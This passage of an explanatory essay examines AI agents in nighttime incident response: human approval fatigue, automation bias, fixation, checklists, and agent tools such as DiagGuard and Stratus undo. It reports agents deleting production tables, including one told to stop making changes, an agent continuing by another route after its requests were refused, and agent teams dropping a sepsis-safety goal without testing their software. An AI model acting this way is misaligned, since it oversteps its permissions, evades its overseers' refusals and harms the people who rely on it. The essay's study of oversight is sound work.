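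There is little public evidence of later accidents in which an agent was repairing a live system. The nearest case is an anonymous one in *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026). Three developers had turned off the approval step for their agents' commands because confirming each one interrupted their work. During debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from production databases. The tables were temporary and the developers had meant to rebuild them, so no harm resulted.

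| Case | Pressure on the agent in the record | Pressure on people in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A frustrated user, who had told it to stop making changes | No deadline reported |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | None | More urgent incidents in some units, with no known link to this one |
| Anonymous developers, 2026 | None | Developers removed approvals to work faster |

In the last case, the developers' wish to save time affected what the agents could do, but an investigator would find no sign of urgency in the agents' prompts. To discover it, the investigator would have to ask who had switched off the approvals and why.

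## What happens when a tired engineer must judge an agent's proposal?

Most companies keep the approval step that those three developers switched off. That step protects a system only if the approver can recognise a bad proposal, and at night the approver may have been asleep a few minutes earlier.

### Approve, reject or investigate

Suppose an alert about failing payments fires at 3 a.m. An AI agent starts investigating at once. By the time the on-call engineer looks at her phone at 3:03, the agent has reported that the payments program keeps crashing because it has too little memory. The agent proposes raising the memory limit and restarting the program.

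The diagnosis is wrong. As in the Valkey problem from SREGym, the database is rejecting the program's password. But nothing in the proposal looks odd. The memory limit really is low, the agent has named the program that is crashing, and a restart is an ordinary repair. To catch the error, the engineer needs evidence that isn't in the proposal:

| Step | What she would find | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
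| Open her laptop and connect to the company's network | | 3 |
| Look up why the program last stopped | It exited with an error, and the system did not kill it for using too much memory | 2 |
| Read the program's last log lines | A failed login to the database | 2 |
| Check the database | It is running and accepts connections | 1 |
| Look for recent password changes | Someone changed the password at 2:55 | 2 |

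The times are guesses for someone who knows the system and is wide awake. They add up to ten minutes, roughly as long as the worst of sleep inertia lasts, so she would be making these checks when she is most impaired.

Approving a proposal without checking it first is sometimes the better choice. Suppose the agent is right 70 percent of the time, about the rate Codex reached on SREGym in a quiet system, and that a restart takes three minutes and an investigation ten. If the engineer approves at once and investigates only if the restart fails, she spends an average of 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 6 minutes before she has fixed the fault or found its cause. If she investigates first, she spends 10 + 0.7 × 3 = 12.1 minutes. Approving at once is faster unless a wrong repair would add more than about 20 minutes of harm (6.1 divided by 0.3). A wrong restart usually does less harm than that, unlike wrongly deleting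 a data folder.

This calculation assumes that she treats a failed restart as evidence against the diagnosis. If she is short of sleep, feedback may influence her less than it should, and the agent may next propose an even higher memory limit.

### What current products ask people to approve

The documentation for Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent includes a sample approval request. In it, the agent reports that a service is slow because of high memory usage, proposes a restart, and warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. The engineer can click Approve or Deny, but the request includes no measurement that the engineer could use to check the stated cause.

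AWS describes a fuller proposal from its Ops Agent (formerly DevOps Agent), with the exact operation, its target and the steps for undoing it. Before running an approved action, the agent checks that it is safe, and afterwards it confirms that the fault has gone. The undo steps help an engineer judge how much harm a wrong approval would do, but not whether the diagnosis is right.

These products mostly require approval for changes but not for reading data. In Review mode, Microsoft's agent still runs read-only commands without asking. AWS keeps the permissions for approved changes in a separate policy, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026). The start-up Resolve AI is stricter. According to its *Mitigation Actions*, the agent only proposes actions, and a person must explicitly approve each one.

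The approval rules have gaps. Microsoft shows the Approve and Deny buttons only for operations on Azure infrastructure, so even in Review mode the agent can send emails or post messages without asking, unless the customer adds other controls. Only people with the agent's administrator role can approve, so an on-call engineer without that role would have to wake someone who has it. Resolve AI rates silencing an alert as low-risk because someone can cancel the silence at any time. A half-asleep engineer has good reason to want an alert silenced, but silencing the wrong one would hide evidence that the fault is still there.

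### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

People had difficulty supervising machines that usually work long before language models existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about operators of chemical plants and other industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. The remaining tasks are typically watching the machine and taking over when something unusual happens, and both are harder than they sound.

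Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An operator who takes over after months of watching an automatic system is inexperienced again, and an abnormal process calls for more skill than usual. If an agent resolves 90 of the 100 pages an engineer would have handled in a year, she practises only on the other ten, which are probably the hardest, and no longer has the easy ones to learn from.

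Taking over also requires an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An engineer woken by a page has had no such preparation, and someone who must act quickly without it can use only a minimum of information.

After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens. Companies install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its work. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

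*Ironies of Automation* supports its argument with examples, not measurements. Recent evidence on whether AI help erodes skill is mixed. In the cybersecurity study *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), people who started with a language model did better on later unaided tasks. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026), novices looking for flaws in software requirements found fewer with a model's help, and learned less if they had that help first.

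### Approving out of habit

If 49 out of 50 proposals are sound, an engineer who approves them all unread will save herself a lot of work and be wrong only once, and nothing will discourage the habit until she approves the unsound one.

Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, ran the largest test of such habits. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company stopped asking most users to approve each command and gave the job to an automated classifier. Users had been approving 97 percent of requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The classifier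 blocked 89 percent of the same commands, regardless of session length.

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Requiring a person's approval as well would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

These testers knew they weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer responsible for live payments. She is also judging a diagnosis with a proposed repair, which resembles a plan more than a single command. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of single commands. Some of those rejections were probably matters of taste, but people do seem to look harder at plans. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

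A long run of approvals is weak evidence that an agent deserves more freedom. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then let it act alone on the kinds they consistently approve. If the engineer was too tired to check the proposals she approved, this procedure could permanently allow the agent to act without review. Refusing a request doesn't always stop an agent either. One practitioner in the study refused several requests, and the agent continued by another route.

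What people see when they decide makes a large difference. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers judge an agent's requests in office tasks such as emailing files. Half of the requests broke a restriction that the user had set at the start, often in a way that nobody could see from the last step alone. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

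| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact action, original restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to its evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

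More information helped, but even with the best display, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than an on-call engineer, who would not expect half of an agent's proposals to be harmful. The last two displays also put all the relevant facts on one screen, which may be why even the volunteers who used them needed only seconds, rather than the ten minutes in the payments example.

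People who miss an error rarely sense that they have missed it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised agents whose work contained defects that produced no visible error. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to deal with the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent much longer on the tasks where they succeeded, perhaps because careful checking finds defects, or just because fixing a defect takes time. A display that helps people find errors sooner could make overconfidence worse. Hossain and colleagues cite a small study, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which one such design gave people false confidence.

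### Trials of wrong advice

Automation bias is over-reliance on automated advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they already have a lot to think about. The best recent trials of advice from language models come from medicine, not operations.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which included evaluating its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

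Doctors who received sound recommendations from an AI model scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed recommendations in three cases scored 73.3 percent, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the whole loss came from those three cases, scores on them fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants chose to consult the model, so the flawed advice misled doctors who could have ignored it. Both groups had a model, so the trial does not show that flawed advice is worse than none.

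A wrong answer can be harder to reject when evidence seems to support it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing a model's answer with its sources. In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought no source supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The sources may not have caused all of this difference, because doctors who were already inclined to accept the model's answer may have judged its sources more favourably. An agent that wrongly blames memory for an outage can likewise link to a genuine reading of a low memory limit, which will seem to support its diagnosis.

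Experience only partly protects people from following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much they contributed to the drop.

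In a setting closer to operations, *Bridging Expertise Gaps* found that people sometimes gave up a correct first answer because a language model gave a wrong one in confident wording, and sometimes ignored correct advice that was worded tentatively. Like the doctors, its participants had not just woken up. Tired people might rely on an agent more because checking takes effort, or might misread a good proposal and refuse it. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition* raises a similar concern about naval staff who use an automated aid to search seabed images for threats, because they may have been awake for many hours before they start.

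### How an engineer and an agent can mislead each other

An engineer woken by an outage sees the agent's diagnosis before she has formed her own, so it can become the first explanation that she later finds hard to drop. In Morrison and colleagues' model of fixation, an adaptive doctor gives new evidence a weight of 0.71 when she is 50 percent confident and 0.45 when she is 80 percent confident. If a fluent report makes the engineer 80 percent confident before she opens a graph, she will start by giving contrary readings less than two-thirds of the weight she would have given them at 50 percent. She may also begin with the graphs the agent linked to, which it found while pursuing the same idea.

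An engineer can also influence the agent when she starts the investigation. AWS's *Autonomous incident response* describes a form in which she explains the incident in her own words and can suggest a starting point, such as a particular measurement. The form also offers ready-made starting points, including "High CPU usage". If she types "payments failing, probably the database again", she gives the agent a hypothesis as well as a symptom.

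*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in medicine. The study gave 21 versions of eight language models 61 difficult published cases, with and without a clinician's list of possible diagnoses. When the clinician's list omitted the true diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis in their own lists 5.4 percentage points less often on average than they did without it. GPT-4o dropped by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting did not get worse. Of the misguided suggestions for next steps that experts thought could lead to death, GPT-4o repeated 78 percent, GPT-5 at high reasoning 26 percent and Gemini 3 Pro at high reasoning 11 percent.

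A good list raised the models' scores by 20.4 points, but part of the gain came from repeating the right answer, which was on the list. The models did this even though the researchers had told them to do their own analysis, and the clinician may mistake the repetition for independent agreement.

Suppose the engineer is 50 percent sure that the database is at fault. An agent that has not heard her guess names the database 70 percent of the time when the database is at fault and 10 percent of the time when it isn't. If the agent names it, the odds rise to 7 to 1, and she should be about 88 percent sure. Now suppose that telling the agent her guess raises those rates to 90 and 40 percent. The same answer then raises the odds only to 2.25 to 1, so she should be about 69 percent sure. If she still feels 88 percent sure, she and the agent have reinforced one idea with little new evidence. Hochstein's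 remark that AI tools add another uncertain signal applies even more when the signal partly repeats the engineer's own guess.

### The case for having an agent at night

The same calculation shows how useful an independent agent can be. An agent that starts from an alarm, as AWS's can, begins before any engineer has a theory to pass on, and it can collect logs and recent changes while the engineer is still waking up. In the payments example, an agent that displayed the failed login next to its memory theory would have saved the engineer most of the ten minutes, even though the theory was wrong.

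Advice that is sometimes wrong can still help on balance. Across all 736 decisions in Chanda and colleagues' study, the model's answers led doctors to correct 110 errors and abandon 23 correct answers, raising their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. If that held for outages, seeing the agent's diagnosis first would be a smaller problem than the research on fixation implies. But doctors with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone, so people may not add much by reviewing a strong system's work.

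An agent could also let engineers sleep, but this conflicts with requiring their approval. An agent that needs permission for every change must still wake an engineer, although it may shorten the time she spends awake. She can sleep through a fault that needs repair only if the agent makes the repair without approval. A company therefore has to compare the agent's errors with those of a newly woken engineer, who may approve the same repair without understanding it.

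Direct measurements of these benefits are scarce. AWS reports that an investigation at Western Governors University took 28 minutes with its agent instead of an estimated two hours, a reduction of 77 percent. That is a vendor's figure for one incident, and it depends on a guess about how long the investigation would have taken without the agent. AWS also gives a worked example in which the agent links a fault to a code change made 47 minutes earlier. AWS suggests that finding this link might take a person 30 minutes, but that figure isn't a measurement either.

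*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) used a more informative design, with a real on-call team of eight engineers. In the treatment phase, one of two eight-week phases, an agent worked on every incident while the engineers still made the decisions. Each engineer was on call for about one week per phase, so one unusually bad week could distort a comparison. No company or researcher appears to have published how many night pages engineers slept through because an agent handled the fault, or how often an agent let them sleep through a real failure.

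## Which countermeasures work for people, and which carry over to agents?

Engineers have long used countermeasures against fixation, tiredness and outside pressure, and developers are now building similar ones into agents. Researchers have tested few of them during real outages. Most of the evidence comes from medical simulations for people and from benchmarks for agents. Each countermeasure acts on a particular mechanism, so one that prevents forgotten steps may do nothing about a wrong diagnosis.

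### A newcomer who has not heard the diagnosis

A colleague who arrives late may notice what the team has missed, because she hasn't been acting on its diagnosis. *Recognizing and Combating Cognitive Bias in Anesthesiology* (Tewfik, Rivoli and Harbell, 2023) describes an anaesthetist who answered an emergency call during throat surgery. The patient had a history of asthma, and the ventilator was having difficulty pushing air into the lungs. The team was treating a tightening of the airways, without success. The anaesthetist checked the equipment from the breathing tube to the machine, looked into the patient's mouth and found that the tube had kinked where the team could not see it. The patient's oxygen level rose quickly after she straightened it.

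The newcomer examined the equipment herself, which is the clearest difference between her and the others who had come to help and accepted the suspected diagnosis. Tewfik and colleagues credit her success to taking in the information "without context", but in their account a colleague told her about the asthma and the suspected cause when she arrived. The case is a teaching example, so it illustrates how a newcomer can help but not how often.

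Morrison and colleagues' model of fixation suggests that what a newcomer hears affects how fixated she becomes. With k = 1, the first doctor's confidence in her wrong diagnosis reaches 86 percent after eight minutes and would eventually approach 93 percent. Suppose a second doctor with the same bias takes over at eight minutes. If she sees the test results but starts at 50 percent, her confidence never passes about 76 percent, because much of the contrary evidence has already arrived. That lower confidence makes it easier for an alternative to overtake the wrong diagnosis. If she instead adopts her colleague's 86 percent, her confidence also ends up near 93 percent.

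A team could therefore tell a newcomer the symptoms, readings and failed repairs, and ask what she thinks is wrong before naming the suspected cause. This takes no longer than an ordinary briefing. No study appears to have compared the two kinds of briefing during outages.

### Reruns and fresh contexts

With agents, an engineer can always bring in a newcomer by starting a new session that receives the alert but not the earlier diagnosis. The engineer can also run several such sessions at once.

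Lu and colleagues measured how much reruns could help by running one agent, ThinkDepth.ai with the model Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, five times on each of 400 failures in an online shop. A single run found the cause 43.5 percent of the time, and at least one of the five runs found it in 62.3 percent of the failures. The agent tended to get the same failures wrong each time, and about two-thirds of its wrong diagnoses were on failures it didn't solve in any of the five runs. If every run had the same independent chance of success, at least one of the five would have found the cause in 94 percent of the failures (1 − 0.565^5).

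Someone must also recognise the right answer among the five. Disagreement between runs suggests that the evidence has not settled the question, but agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because the runs share weaknesses, such as failing to suspect the bad disk in SREGym. A different model in a different program is likely to make a better newcomer.

A fresh agent session can also take over an investigation in progress. The handoff note it receives, like a briefing between colleagues, should keep readings and failed repairs separate from the suspected cause, though no one seems to have tested this directly in outage work.

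### Written alternatives with a test for each

Writing down several possible causes can help people recall one they know about but haven't considered. It also makes it harder to return to a favourite without noticing. But a longer list is not enough, as the failure of Rudolph's vagabonding residents showed. A useful list also includes a test for each cause and a result that would rule it out:

| Possible cause of failed payments | Test | Drop the idea if |
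|---|---|---|
| The latest release | Roll it back on one server | That server still fails |
| An overloaded database | Compare its load with the same hour last week | The load is normal |
| An expired security certificate | Read the expiry date | The date is still in the future |

The engineer should finish one test before starting the next, unless colleagues can run them in parallel. Otherwise, the list may lead her to jump between half-tested ideas.

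The evidence for this technique is indirect. Tewfik and colleagues recommend deliberately considering alternatives as one strategy, but they report that no published evidence supports a related method, in which doctors check for diagnoses too dangerous to miss. Rudolph's comparison of vagabonding and adaptive residents supports adding tests to the list, but she did not give anyone a list.

The program running an agent can enforce the rule by rejecting any final diagnosis until the agent has tested the alternatives. This could waste time when the fault is obvious, so it makes most sense before a repair that is hard to undo.

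### Crisis checklists

A crisis checklist sets out the steps for an emergency so that people under stress do not have to remember them all. In *Medical crisis checklists in the emergency department*, Dryver, Forberg and colleagues (2021) tested checklists with 41 teams in four Swedish emergency departments. During their normal shifts, the teams treated a mannequin for one of eight crises, such as septic shock or poisoning. In half of the 76 simulations, a checklist appeared on a screen everyone could see. Teams carried out a median of 38.8 percent of the appropriate treatments without a checklist and 85.7 percent with one.

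Several smaller or earlier simulations had results in the same direction. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* summarises three of them, and *A simulation-based pilot study of crisis checklists in the emergency department* reports another. The last row of the table comes from a primary care trial with less encouraging results.

| Setting | Measure | Without checklist | With checklist |
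|---|---|---|---|
| Operating theatre | Life-saving steps missed | 23% | 6% |
| Surgical ward | Critical steps missed | 33% | 10% |
| Intensive care | Key steps carried out | 7 | 9 |
| Emergency department, pilot | Performance score | 56.3% | 81.9% |
| Emergency department, 41 teams | Median share of treatments carried out | 38.8% | 85.7% |
| Primary care | Median time to adequate treatment for low blood sugar | 756 seconds | 632 seconds |

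The large effect in the emergency departments is weak evidence about fixation, because the researchers told the teams the diagnosis would be obvious and an investigator selected the right checklist for them. Doctors ordered the standard first treatment in all but three of the 76 simulations, with or without a checklist, so the benefit came mainly from later, less familiar steps. A team with a wrong diagnosis might open the wrong checklist and carry out the wrong treatment more thoroughly.

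*Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* (Dryver, Knutsson and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of 100 simulations at 22 primary care health centres. Checklists shortened the time to only one of ten treatments. Ten independent comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one false positive (1 − 0.95^10), so even that result is weak evidence.

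This result is still the most relevant to diagnosis. The staff had to discover that an unconscious patient had dangerously low blood sugar. Their general checklist included treatments to consider before they had a diagnosis. Engineers who don't know the cause of an outage could use a similar list, with entries such as full disks, expired certificates and changes made in the last week.

Other differences may explain why the checklists helped so little in primary care. All the teams had just heard a lecture on the same emergencies. Their checklists were posters on the wall and a board on the emergency trolley, whereas each emergency department team had someone operating the screen. Reminders also could not fix some problems, such as staff using the adrenaline injector incorrectly on 28 of 37 occasions.

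For outages, the trials best support checklists for known procedures that engineers rarely perform. At GitLab, a checklist note that the copying program waits silently might have kept the engineer from deleting the folder again.

### Practice and awareness training

The primary care trial also provides some evidence that practice helps. After the first scenario, the teams received feedback and could try out their own emergency equipment. The median time to give oxygen fell from 186 seconds in the first scenario to 96 seconds in the second. The two patients had different conditions, so practice may not account for the whole improvement. On-call engineers could also rehearse moving to the backup site or using break-glass access, and would find out before an outage whether their permissions work.

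The case for teaching people about fixation is weaker. Tewfik and colleagues consider awareness an essential first step but not sufficient. People often feel immune to biases they know about, and more cognitively sophisticated people are more prone to this blind spot. A warning against fixation could also lead people into vagabonding, where they move between diagnoses without fully testing any of them. Simulations in which the first diagnosis is wrong would let engineers practise dropping it and then testing a better one fully.

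### DiagGuard

Lu and colleagues built a kind of checklist for agents after studying 5,000 diagnoses. For each of 500 failures, they mapped how the fault had spread from one service to the next, then compared this route with where the agents had looked. They also examined all 154 wrong diagnoses that ThinkDepth.ai made with two models. These are some of the errors they found, and one diagnosis could contain several:

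| Error | Share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 50 wrong diagnoses | Share of Qwen 3.5 Plus's 104 wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Never compared readings with a healthy period | 26% | 52% |
| Never tested a claimed link between two services | 54% | 68% |
| Trusted the most striking anomaly too much | 42% | 33% |
| Kept an early hypothesis despite later conflicting evidence | 28% | 35% |
| Abandoned a source of evidence after an error or empty result | 0% | 13% |

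Fixation, or keeping a hypothesis despite conflicting evidence, appeared in about a third of the wrong diagnoses. Unexamined evidence was more common, which matches the other studies of agents.

DiagGuard uses prompts and tools to give an existing agent two additional components, neither of which contains the answer. The Grounder gives the agent a profile of the available data before its first query, so it is less likely to overlook a whole class of evidence. The Verifier makes the agent review commonly skipped or misread evidence before it starts, and later reconcile its draft diagnosis with what it has found.

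In one test, a disk fault on a storage machine slowed requests elsewhere in the system. The ordinary agent blamed an advertising service whose readings were always noisy, and it never examined the storage machines. With DiagGuard, the agent went on to check the storage machines and found the fault.

Lu and colleagues tested DiagGuard in 14 combinations of agent, model and benchmark, and accuracy rose in all of them, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. The smallest and largest gains both came from a benchmark with only 57 failures, so they amount to 2 and 20 more correct diagnoses. The agent that gained most had solved only two failures without DiagGuard. The median gain on that benchmark was 10.5 points, or six failures.

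The 400 failures from the online shop give a steadier estimate, with each version run five times:

| Version | Correct in a single run | Correct in at least one of five runs | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 43.5% | 62.3% | $0.09 |
| With Verifier only | 47.6% | 65.8% | $0.17 |
| With Grounder only | 48.0% | 67.3% | $0.10 |
| With both | 52.5% | 73.0% | $0.16 |

Extra computation alone probably does not explain the improvement, because the version with only the Verifier processed the most text and gained the least. The two components also seem to address different errors, since their separate gains of 4.1 and 4.5 points add up to almost the 9.0 points gained with both.

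DiagGuard helped agents collect evidence more than it helped them understand it. On the 57-failure benchmark, the share of runs in which the agent abandoned a source of evidence fell from 15.1 to 4.7 percent, but agents misread which service a measurement described no less often than before (11.8 percent before and 13.6 percent after). The gains may also be smaller with stronger models. Without DiagGuard, replacing Qwen with Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised ThinkDepth.ai's accuracy on the original 500 failures from 79.2 to 90.0 percent. Lu and colleagues did not test DiagGuard with Sonnet.

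### Page limits, handovers and rest

The best-known limits on night work come from Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*, which recommends at most two incidents per 12-hour shift because an incident takes about six hours on average, including the repair, analysis and written review. The book also recommends at least eight engineers for a team at one site. With two on call at a time in week-long shifts, each engineer is on call one week in four.

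These numbers come from workload and experience at Google, not from a study of sleep or errors. A limit of two incidents also gives little protection against sleep debt, because an engineer who is woken twice every night for a week stays within it. A separate limit on night pages would protect sleep more directly and give the company a reason to fix false alerts that lead people to ignore their phones.

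Google's book also recommends splitting on-call work between sites in distant time zones, so that each covers its own daytime. This avoids sleep inertia and the low point of the body clock. Sleep research strongly supports the reasoning, but nobody seems to have directly compared outage response with and without such a rotation. The main risk is that facts get lost when an outage outlasts a shift. But the incoming engineer can also offer a fresh view if the handover starts with readings and failed repairs.

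Companies without a second site can let engineers start late after a night call, which shortens their time awake and lets them partly recover from a short night. The closest evidence is the trial of nap breaks for medical residents on 24-hour shifts. Companies still decide by custom how much rest an engineer needs after an hour-long call at 3 a.m.

Many companies also require a second person to approve destructive commands. This is meant to catch slips such as GitLab's, where the engineer ran the right command on the wrong machine. A colleague can catch that only if she can see which machine the command will affect and takes the time to look. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved the dangerous command they saw, so a second person may add little, especially at night, when she may have just woken up.

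Making the command reversible is often a better safeguard. If GitLab's engineer had moved the folder instead of deleting it, he could have moved it back.

Time off and limits on pages have no direct counterpart for agents. A fresh session serves some of the same purposes as a handover. A second check on commands carries over well and may work better as software, as it did in Anthropic's experiment.

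### A coordinator and a spokesperson

Google's book separates three jobs to protect responders from outside pressure. An incident commander tracks the whole response and assigns work. An operations lead directs the repair, and only the operations team changes the system. A communications lead updates customers and executives. Google adapted this arrangement from one emergency services use for fires and other disasters.

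A spokesperson reduces interruptions, which gives engineers more time to test a diagnosis. She can also keep pressure from distorting their view of the stakes, as long as she passes on facts that affect the choice of repair and holds back repeated requests for news.

Most of the evidence for these roles is that teams customarily use them. Maguire's cases show how much time coordination takes, but also that a single coordinator can become a bottleneck. Researchers could compare the number of interruptions and risky repairs in similar outages with and without a spokesperson.

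A similar filter might help an agent, although the one Jiang and Tang tried helped Gemini 2.5 Pro much more than GPT-4o. As with people, the filter should let through facts that change what the agent ought to do.

### Does a second agent supply fresh eyes?

Companies could also have one agent review another's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this and other ways of organising agents. Each team had a project manager and eight coding agents, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the teams built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient.

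The agents could not treat every patient with sepsis and stay within budget. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so they could afford to treat only 14 of the 100 test patients, although 28 had sepsis. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would give up. The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams running on Claude Mythos Preview than for a single agent running on the same model. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two other models.

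Review did not reliably close the gap. The researchers tried giving each coder a separate reviewer, having coders review one another, having the manager review the work, and telling reviewers to test the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models but not others. The most reliable arrangement combined written safety goals with one agent that was responsible for the safety of the finished system and could change any part of it.

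The problem seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves it to others to act. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often than single agents did and were less likely to fix a danger they had found. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The gap shrank to about 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the system, found harm and tried to fix it. However, the model that judged these behaviours had access to the outcome of each run, so hindsight may have strengthened the link between the behaviours and the scores.

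This experiment was about a conflict between safety and cost, not outages or wrong diagnoses. Diffusion of responsibility explained much less of the gap in a second task, recommending news articles. Still, the same division of work could easily arise in an outage. One agent might repair the database and another confirm that the command was correct, while neither checks whether customers can pay. A company could make one agent or engineer responsible for that check, with authority to stop or reverse any repair.

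A reviewing agent also lacks a newcomer's fresh view if it first reads the original agent's diagnosis. It should start its own investigation from the alert and compare conclusions afterwards.

### Stopping conditions and undo

A team can guard against plan continuation by deciding in advance when to stop. Before moving traffic to a backup site, for example, it might agree to reverse the move if more than 2 percent of requests fail for three minutes. An engineer starting a long rebuild might agree to restore a backup instead if the rebuild isn't half finished by 4 a.m. Such a condition provides a clear signal to stop, which is usually missing in plan continuation. It also lets people decide before they have put in effort that might make them reluctant to stop.

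Knight Capital had no such rule for disconnecting its trading system. But the case for stopping conditions in outages rests on reasoning and examples like this one, not on trials. Tewfik and colleagues found no published evidence for related rules in medicine that tell doctors when they have gathered enough information.

Agents provide a better test, because software can enforce the condition. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe how the Stratus agent undoes failed repairs. It measures how bad the outage is with a weighted sum:

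Severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

Stratus records the state of the system before a repair, runs up to 20 commands, and then measures the severity again. If the severity has risen, a separate part of the program restores the recorded state. In one example, severity rises from 15 to 30 during a bad repair and returns to 15 after the undo. Stratus allows temporary rises, so it keeps a repair that takes the severity from 12 to 18 and then to 9. If every undo works, no completed attempt can leave the system with a higher severity than it had at the start.

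Stratus can then try something else, up to nine times. Chen and colleagues tested the value of this on 13 problems with GPT-4o:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Retries with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

Retrying hardly helped unless Stratus first undid the failed repair. The sample is small, but the difference is large. Clark and colleagues also credit undo and retry for Stratus's repair rate, which was the highest in their quiet system but not after they added disturbances.

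Undo limits the harm a wrong repair can do and lets the agent try again, but it does not correct a wrong diagnosis, so the agent may repeat the same idea. The benchmark can also count a lucky repair as a success. On a second set of 18 problems, Stratus solved nine, but in eight problems it benefited from faults that disappeared when the affected program restarted. Many real faults, such as a wrong setting, would return after a restart.

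Some actions can't be undone. Stratus refuses commands it can't reverse or replaces them with safer ones, such as moving a file instead of deleting it. At Knight, a severity rule could in principle have put the new code back on the seven servers, but nothing could have reversed the trades. The rule also depends on what the monitoring counts, so a repair that silently corrupts customers' data may set off no alerts.

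Undoing a repair is even harder when it changes files, a database and an outside service, because each keeps its own history or none. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes marking every change an agent makes with a shared identifier, so that the program can find and reverse them together. Reversing one agent's work must also leave other agents' changes intact. Stratus avoids this problem by letting only one of its agents change the system at a time, much like Google's rule that only the operations team may make changes. In a real outage, this restriction would also have to apply to the engineers.

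Companies have reported good results from agents in production, but *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) notes that every such report comes from the operator that built the agent. An independent trial could give the same agent real incidents, with and without the ability to undo its changes, and count the repairs that made an incident worse.
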